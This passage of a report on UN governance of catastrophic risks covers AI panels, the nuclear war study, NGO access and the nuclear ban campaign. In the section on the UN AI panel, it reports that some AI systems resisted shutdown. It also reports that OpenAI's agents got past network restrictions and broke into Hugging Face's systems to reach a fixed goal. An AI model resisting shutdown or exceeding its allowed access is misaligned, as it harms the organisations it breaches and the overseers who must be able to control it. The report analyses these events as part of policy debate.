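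- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share warnings.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added systems for verifying that states keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.
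- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. He warned against frightening language about AI and argued for wider use of open-source tools, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power.

The speakers disagreed about who was to blame. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to keep going, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. If Altman is right that companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence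 that they can keep them safe, and Bengio is right that they have no convincing technical solutions, the companies should already be holding back.

All four wanted companies or governments to disclose more about incidents. Disclosure may be the easiest place to start, because a government can share a warning without accepting limits on its own AI industry. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week, but outside the Council.

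The Council does not appear to have decided anything. The meeting was a briefing, which does not require an outcome, and two of the five permanent members objected to international control. The American representative said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. Two months later Guterres was still urging the Council to support common baselines for frontier AI and agreed methods of checking risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

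### How attention fades

For the 2026 edition of its Global Risk Report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries about 28 risks. They rated inaction on climate change the most important. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply, including about their potential to concentrate power. Political risks also became more prominent, and 36 per cent of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year.

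Biological risks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance than any other risk in the survey. The UN attributes this to a shift in attention in the six years since COVID-19. Six years without another pandemic are weak evidence that the danger has passed, though opinions may have changed for good reasons, such as better vaccines. If a new pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, the chance of six years without one would be 89 per cent. Some experts also think the danger is growing. Amodei told the Council that AI, one of the fastest-rising concerns in the survey, could help people develop biological weapons.

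Attention does not always fade so quickly. Climate inaction stayed at the top of the list even though environmental risks as a group lost a little importance. A yearly climate conference may help keep attention on it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because attention to pandemics faded even though the World Health Assembly also meets every year. Another reason is that people can see the effects of climate change every summer, while there is little to see between pandemics.

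Respondents still considered joint action by governments the most effective response to global risks. That is encouraging for supporters of summits, although people whom the UN counts as stakeholders may favour international cooperation more than most people do.

### Whether attention leads to action

AI offers a partial test because it has received a lot of attention from two UN bodies with different powers. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel in 2025 and has established regular discussions of military AI. The Security Council has held at least four formal meetings on AI since 2023 but has created little to follow them up. Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security as it left the Council at the end of 2025. Only three of the other fourteen members supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

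The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* examines why the UN Security Council has done so little about AI in armed conflict. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries, and struggles to establish who is responsible for harm that AI enables. Creating a new body to address these problems would require more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. The paper concludes that the Council mostly has the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. It expects permanent members to resist rules on the military systems they are developing, but to be more open to using AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

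This suggests that attention helps mainly where the body involved can act without the consent of every powerful state. The comparison is imperfect, since creating a panel of scientists requires much less of governments than restricting their weapons or companies would. The attention also may not have caused the new institution, because the same advances in AI could have prompted both the speeches and the institution.

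The Center also argues that debates can matter without producing decisions. When governments repeatedly endorse an idea such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, the opposite view becomes harder to defend. The idea may slowly become customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, so the states with the most advanced AI could exempt themselves.

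At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to keep the subject on the agenda for almost all of that time.

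## How scientific panels and research groups supply evidence

Once a risk is on the agenda, governments need evidence that they are prepared to accept. Some comes from panels of scientists that governments set up to assess and report on the research. Universities, think tanks and foundations supply more, often without being asked. A government that dislikes a finding can still reject sound evidence from either source by questioning who produced it.

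### The climate panel and line-by-line approval

The best-known official panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. It does no new research but assesses the published literature in very long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

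Government delegates approve a report's summary line by line, with the scientists in the room, and each line requires consensus. The scientists can reject changes that conflict with the full report. Governments can therefore weaken or omit a finding, but they should not be able to insert a false one.

The benefit is that a government that has accepted every line finds it hard to dispute the science in later treaty talks. One drawback is that governments can remove politically awkward facts. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments approving a summary on cutting emissions removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the analysis. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes this approval process as a sharper threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding.

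The process is also slow. A full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. That pace would be a serious problem for assessments of AI. The UN's AI panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years if the trend continued.

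### The International AI Safety Report

Governments chose a faster arrangement for AI. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report and chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it brings and how to make it safer.

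Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the report. According to Bengio (2026), the advisers gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any policy. The authors had full discretion over the content.

Governments do not approve the report's text, so it can come out every year and include findings they dislike. But this also lets a government ignore the report without contradicting itself.

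### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set up an AI panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel must publish one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and may add shorter briefs on specific topics. It assesses existing research and does not commission new studies.

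An open call for members in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names, taking account of expertise, region, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. UN staff could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

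The earlier consensus ended with the appointments. The United States asked for a recorded vote in February 2026 and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Ukraine abstained because it believed the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements.

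The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that sets their rules of procedure. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the experts to write their own rules. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed, and the panel's findings do not need approval from governments or the UN.

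Governments restricted the panel to the "non-military domain". A June 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used that phrase only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The July draft applied the limit to the panel's own activities, and the final resolution kept it. The panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command systems, although either could contribute to a catastrophe.

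The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and found that some systems had resisted shutdown, Rudaw reports. They also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence.

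The first brief followed on 21 September and covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It came ten weeks after the incident and two days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's members relied on the companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent AI evaluator METR, and wider research. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations, according to the web page for the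 panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

Three researchers based in Sweden, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected to the brief's approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left harmful shortcuts open. They see the incident as a failure of security and oversight, for which corporate liability law already offers a remedy. They also accuse the panel of treating text that the agents produced as proof of human-like motives, for instance when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to help the group.

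The criticism of the language is fair, especially since the panel had warned readers not to take such words literally. But however their messages are interpreted, the agents got past network restrictions and compromised two companies' systems. The two explanations are also compatible. A system that reaches its goal by means its developers did not want is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and a company that fails to contain it may also be negligent. The panel acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also noted another weakness of liability for catastrophic risks, which is that the losses could be too large for one company to cover.

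The panel's leaders may find it harder to stay neutral themselves than to keep its reports neutral. Two days after the panel published a brief without recommendations, Bengio told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI. Members serve in a personal capacity and keep their own opinions, but a government that opposes licensing could easily mistake his view for the panel's.

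### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The last broad UN study of nuclear war's effects dates from 1988. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly ordered a new one in *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). A panel of 21 unpaid scientists must examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, farming, public health and the world economy, from the first days to decades later. Unlike the AI panel, it can commission studies and computer modelling. According to the United Nations, its members' fields include nuclear and radiation studies and atmospheric science. The Assembly will consider the panel's report in 2027.

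Ireland and New Zealand proposed the study of the effects of nuclear war. It passed in committee with 144 votes in favour, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). Only France, Russia and Britain voted against. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote against it. The Assembly could therefore create the panel despite the objections of three nuclear-armed states, which a body that decides by consensus could not have done.

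Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* describes a consultation the panel held with governments, scientists and others in New York on 30 April 2026, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. The nuclear powers have often repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In a May 2026 statement on the study's purpose, the UN's disarmament office argued that someone must also explain why (UNODA, 2026). Better estimates of the harm could strengthen the case for restraint, but the states with the most to learn from the report mostly declined to support it.

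| Panel | Authors | Governments' control over the text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer scientists | Approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years per assessment |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts under one chair | Nominees comment but have no veto | Yearly |
| UN AI panel | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints | None, but the subject must be non-military | Yearly, with briefs in between |
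| UN nuclear war panel | 21 experts whom the Secretary-General appoints | None, but members keep states informed of progress | One report, due in 2027 |

### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The resolution that created the AI panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments hear the panel's findings, compare policies and discuss cooperation. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed the first meeting as an attempt to work out how to govern a technology that is changing faster than the rules for it.

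The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also gives 163 countries. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members took part, but this figure probably counts the states that were eligible to attend, which included every member. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI.

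The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first.

Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their own summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

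- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its benefits against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still decide which countries benefit, so they require sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

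Loss of control does not appear on this list, although the panel had presented its warnings about AI agents at the same meeting. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a later workshop had mixed but mostly positive views of Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. In January, the Center on International Cooperation had warned against two days of scripted national statements in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), and had advised the organisers to plan across the first two Dialogues.

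The second meeting of the Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and governments will have more to decide than at the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Later that year the Assembly will review the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

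### How independent research groups take part

Research groups outside these panels have no formal role in most negotiations, so they look for moments when officials need expertise. They are most closely involved when they write a UN report jointly with officials. Outside researchers helped write the definition of global catastrophic risk that a UN office published under its own name in a 2023 briefing. The briefing's first author, Maxime Stauffer, co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva. Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani, who also worked on it, are researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.

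The Simon Institute also briefs and trains diplomats. This matters most to small missions, where one person may follow AI along with several unrelated subjects. Such briefings are probably among the more effective methods, but they are the hardest to study because they leave little public record.

Other groups work mainly through publications. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm publishes a regular report on catastrophic risks. It also published a survey of the institutions that deal with these risks, which Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp wrote at the Cambridge centre, so the organisations in this field overlap a good deal.

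UN University is a research body within the UN system and has academic freedom. Its *Governance of AI* lists policy briefs on how to organise global AI governance. It also includes advice on how the new scientific panel should approach risk. That advice appeared three weeks after the Assembly created the panel.

The T20, the G20's network of think tanks, follows the G20's yearly calendar. Think tanks in the host country collect policy briefs and present joint recommendations to their government, which chairs the G20 that year. Because the chair changes every year, an idea that one host leaves out may need new supporters under the next.

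Groups can also comment on a text while diplomats are still negotiating it. When the UN began to design the AI panel, a Swedish university laboratory sent proposals in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) used lessons from earlier bodies to suggest how the panel could combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. They revised the paper to respond to the zero draft, the first full text, which negotiators had circulated on 19 March.

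Most such proposals compete with many others. For the Geneva Dialogue, the think tank CFG asked for a paper on which of today's decisions about AI could not be reversed by future generations. UN ODET's list of the four areas of agreement includes nothing about this proposal.

### Tracing an idea into a UN resolution

It is easier to show that a group made a proposal than that the proposal changed anything, but the nuclear war panel is one of the clearer cases. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a scientific advisory group, whose co-chair Zia Mian also helps lead a research programme on global security at Princeton University. In a 2023 report to the treaty's members, the group called for a global study of nuclear war's effects. According to Inter Press Service, which quotes the proposal, the study would cover climatic, environmental, physical and social effects "in the weeks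 to decades following nuclear war". The group also wanted to know whether these effects could interact and cause "cascading humanitarian consequences".

A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 calls for a study of the physical effects and societal consequences "in the days, weeks and decades following a nuclear war". Its preamble refers to "complex, cascading impacts" on global systems.

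Three facts suggest that the group's proposal influenced the resolution. The proposal came earlier, the wording is unusually close, and the resolution's two sponsors, Ireland and New Zealand, both belong to the treaty and so would have received the group's advice. But the resolution does not mention the group. It cites the UN study of the 1980s, the Assembly resolutions that led to it and recent advances in climate modelling, any of which could have suggested a new study. The group probably shaped the mandate's wording, but it is much less clear whether Ireland and New Zealand would have proposed a study without it. An early draft of the resolution, or an account by one of the diplomats who wrote it, would be better evidence than the similar wording.

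Shared wording can also be misleading evidence of influence, because researchers borrow from diplomats too. Morse (2025) built the Oxford recommendations on the zero draft's description of a "multidisciplinary, independent and evidence-based" panel. The final resolution also calls the panel multidisciplinary and its assessments evidence-based. The language in both comes from the zero draft, but comparing only the Oxford paper and the resolution might suggest that the researchers had supplied it. The same caution applies when a group cites UN documents that resemble its recommendations as proof of its influence.

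### Funding and narrow membership

The AI panel has named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. But in July 2026 Tucker and colleagues pointed out that its report did not disclose the amounts, the conditions attached or the members' individual interests. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke, who doubts that the panel can be fully free of the industry's influence.

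Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. There is also a case for including some industry members, since companies know things about their most advanced systems that outsiders do not, and four members cannot outvote the other 36. Disclosure would still help readers judge for themselves. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also want a committee that can exclude members from subjects in which they have an interest, and pooled funding, so that no donor pays for a particular report. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, so she is not simply hostile to it.

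Independent groups raise similar questions. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the Cambridge centre and has given it money, and a Swedish businessman endowed the Global Challenges Foundation. Donors like these can support work on unlikely disasters that governments neglect. But the UN may then hear a few people's views about which risks matter from several organisations and mistake them for independent agreement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who work in the field, raised a related concern in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the field's most influential approach rests on a moral outlook that few people share.

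The official AI panels overlap too, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Participants at the workshop that Tanner and colleagues describe saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international forums, and credited it partly to the two reports. Many other experts worked on each report, and both groups read much the same research, so they would probably have agreed to some extent even without a shared leader. But agreement between the reports should count for less than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

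A related complaint is that members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI understate their disagreements. The panel has a mandate to document disagreement among scientists as well as consensus, but its preliminary report mostly presents a shared view, with a note that no member endorses every point. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish competing positions and state its confidence in each finding. The IPCC already rates its confidence in its findings, and the AI panel could do the same without giving governments a veto.

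The same critics asked on 8 July why the panel had given frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis resembled the research interests of the panel's best-known members. The next day, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The break-in supports the panel's choice of subject, but the panel still has not explained how it ranks risks.

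## How campaigners and civil society take part

Research groups mostly offer governments evidence and advice, while campaigners press them for a particular decision, such as a ban on a weapon. Campaigners are part of civil society, the organisations outside government and business, such as charities, religious groups and professional bodies. UN documents usually call these groups non-governmental organisations (NGOs). NGOs can watch many UN negotiations and speak at some, but only governments make the decisions.

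### Access to the UN

Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body of 54 states, to consult NGOs. ECOSOC's 1996 resolution *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* sets the current rules. It provides for two kinds of consultative status and a list of other useful organisations, called the Roster.

| | General status | Special status | Roster |
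|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Large organisations active in most of ECOSOC's subjects | Organisations with expertise in a few of them | Organisations that can help occasionally |
| Observer seats at public meetings | Yes | Yes | Only in their own field |
| Length of written statements | 2,000 words | 500 words to ECOSOC, 1,500 to its commissions | As for special status, but only by invitation |
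| Speaking | ECOSOC and its commissions | Mainly the commissions | Commissions, on request |
| Proposing agenda items | Yes | No | No |

Consultative status lets an NGO enter UN buildings and hold side events (talks and panels alongside the official meeting). Even general status gives it little control over the agenda, because a commission takes up an NGO's proposal only if two-thirds of the members voting agree. Article 71 of the UN Charter covers only ECOSOC. The General Assembly and the Security Council have no equivalent arrangement and decide case by case which outsiders to hear.

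Organisations can also seek accreditation to a single UN conference. Those with consultative status normally get it on request. Others must apply to the conference's staff and disclose their funding, membership and governing board. Governments then have 14 days to comment before a committee of states decides. Accredited groups may submit papers, and the chair may let them speak briefly, but under the 1996 resolution taking part "does not entail a negotiating role".

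Campaigners usually cannot attend the final bargaining. Observer seats cover only public meetings, and delegates tend to settle the hardest points in private, where small groups of states trade one phrase for another. Campaigners must then rely on friendly delegates to tell them what is happening and to propose wording on their behalf. Privacy makes it easier for a government to concede a point, because nobody at home is watching, but it also means that outsiders may never learn which state removed a proposal.

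Some organisations cannot attend even the public meetings. A committee of 19 states reviews applications for consultative status and recommends to ECOSOC which to accept. At its May 2026 session it approved 90 of 463 applications, according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session*. It approved 71 of the 102 new applications but only 19 of the 361 it had deferred at earlier sessions.

A member state can repeatedly delay an application by asking more questions. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* describes how India held up the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, for 15 years. ISHR and CIVICUS both campaign for wider access. The approval rate for delayed applications is low partly because the committee deals with the easy cases first, but that does not readily explain why the rate fell from 17 per cent in January to 5 per cent in May. Human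 rights groups probably suffer most from these delays, but a group that criticised a committee member's nuclear weapons could face the same treatment.

### The campaign for a nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how much campaigners can achieve under these rules when enough governments support them. Two organisations were especially important: the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that a physicians' group started in 2006, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Unlike an ordinary NGO, the ICRC has wartime duties that governments gave it under the Geneva Conventions, and it has its own observer seat at the General Assembly.

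For decades governments had mostly discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack. *Towards a humanitarian ban on nuclear weapons* (Minor, 2016) describes a deliberate effort to shift the discussion to what the weapons do to people. Minor worked for Article 36, a British group that favoured a ban. The ICRC's president took up the theme in a 2010 speech, and the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement passed a resolution on it in 2011.

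Norway then held a conference on the subject in Oslo in March 2013. Representatives of 128 governments and relief agencies concluded there that no adequate humanitarian response to a nuclear explosion would be possible, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*. This was the Red Cross's main argument, and it was persuasive because the Red Cross would have to provide much of the help. Seventy years after Hiroshima, the ICRC pointed out that Japanese Red Cross hospitals were still treating survivors for cancers caused by radiation.

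ICAN coordinated the campaigners in Oslo and gathered more than 500 of them for a forum just before the conference. It was not wholly independent of the host, since it had opened its Geneva office in 2011 with a Norwegian government grant. Even so, Norway, a member of NATO, later voted against negotiating the ban that ICAN wanted.

Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states present. ICAN's Beatrice Fihn argued there that the only reasonable conclusion was to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, according to Los Alamos Study Group's *146 states meet in Mexico to discuss humanitarian impacts of nuclear weapons* (2014). The Mexican chair's summary came close to this position. IAPMC reports that it called for a diplomatic process that would finish by the 70th anniversary of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. Negotiations had not begun by that anniversary,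 in August 2015.

The third conference took place in Vienna in December 2014. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had boycotted the first two, but Britain and the United States came to this one. Minor takes their attendance as a sign that they could no longer ignore the movement. At the end, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 countries eventually endorsed the pledge.

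### From conferences to a treaty

The conferences could not launch treaty negotiations themselves, so supporters turned to the General Assembly. In 2016 a UN working group in Geneva, open to every state, discussed what to do next. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. ICAN brought 130 campaigners to Geneva and gave the chair an appeal for a ban, signed by 838 parliamentarians from 42 countries. In August the working group recommended negotiations, according to ICAN.

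The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution to start negotiations on a nuclear weapon ban treaty on 27 October 2016, by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Reif (2016) reports in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* that the major nuclear powers had pressed states not to support the resolution. The full Assembly confirmed the decision in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *UN General Assembly confirms resolution to launch nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* (2016).

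Two clauses in this mandate helped the campaigners. The talks would follow the Assembly's rules, so states could adopt the treaty by vote instead of by consensus. The talks would also take place with the "participation and contribution" of international organisations and civil society. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016) reproduces the mandate's text.

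Governments negotiated the treaty for about four weeks between March and July 2017, while ICAN and its partners ran side events and lobbied delegates. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. It did so under public pressure, after a petition by a peace group, the Dutch Red Cross and a bank led the Dutch parliament to take up the issue. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands, which still relied on NATO's nuclear weapons, cast the only vote against.

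ICAN's representative and the ICRC's president both spoke when the treaty opened for signature that September, and ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo in December. The treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect, so ICAN lobbied governments to ratify it and in 2019 helped run a workshop at the UN for about 40 countries. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

### The first review conference

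Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that 75 states had joined by then and 26 more had signed but not ratified. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the Hiroshima bombing at 13, and Melissa Parke, director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), addressed the opening session. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke later that week for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which founded ICAN (IPPNW, 2026).

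In *TPNW First Review Conference*, ICAN asked other groups to share their plans before the conference so that it could help coordinate their statements, side events and lobbying. ICAN says it also hosted a discussion with Austria and Mexico on the dangers of using AI in nuclear command systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to study military uses, so side events like this are one of the few ways to raise the subject at the UN.

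At the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but did not agree on how to pay for it in the longer term, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In their declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Consensus on deterrence was much easier to reach because no state with nuclear weapons belongs to the treaty. Representatives of ICAN and the ICRC sat beside the conference's president at the closing press conference.

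### Whether the ban has made a difference

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026), and critics regard their absence as decisive. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the General Assembly's president told the review conference that he expected the total to grow. Germany, which relies on American nuclear protection, argued in 2016 that disarmament could not realistically advance without the states that have the weapons. In 2017 the US State Department called the treaty a distraction at best and divisive at worst.

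In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, Alexander Kmentt (2021) answers these criticisms in detail. He is an Austrian diplomat who helped to lead the process, so he is defending his own work. He sees the ban as the one important step that other states could take by themselves, though he does not claim that it can remove any warheads while the nuclear powers stay out. Those other states also have a security interest in taking this step, because a nuclear war would harm countries outside the conflict. Kmentt expects states to give up a weapon more readily once it is illegal and morally unacceptable, and says that bans on biological and chemical weapons similarly provided a legal basis for eliminating them.

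The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a closer precedent for a nuclear ban than the biological and chemical weapons conventions, because campaigners and sympathetic governments created it without the largest military powers. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it at the start, and the United States and Russia both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests that a ban can influence states outside it. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared Russia. A norm against nuclear weapons might also weaken when states feel threatened, which is when it is most needed.

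Critics also worry that the ban puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies, where campaigners cannot operate freely. Kmentt replies that the treaty is directed at the weapons, not at any country, and that open debate is a normal part of democracy. Both points are true, but if public pressure led only democracies to disarm, their rivals would still gain an advantage.

There is some evidence that the movement has influenced countries under American nuclear protection. According to Minor, Japan refused to sign a joint statement on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2012, but signed the next one in 2013 after criticism from survivors, parliamentarians and the mayor of Nagasaki. The treaty's scientific advisers probably also helped shape the UN's new study of nuclear war. These are changes in what governments say and study, but Japan still has not joined the treaty, and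 no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it. Arsenals might have grown anyway, so their growth does not prove that the ban has failed, but supporters cannot yet point to any reduction in the risk of nuclear war.

### Campaigns for limits on AI

Campaigners have also asked for international prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses. On 22 September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its signatories included over 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, among them ten Nobel laureates and staff from leading AI companies. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, with strong means of enforcement. The call left the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers suggested several, including bans on giving AI control of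 nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission.

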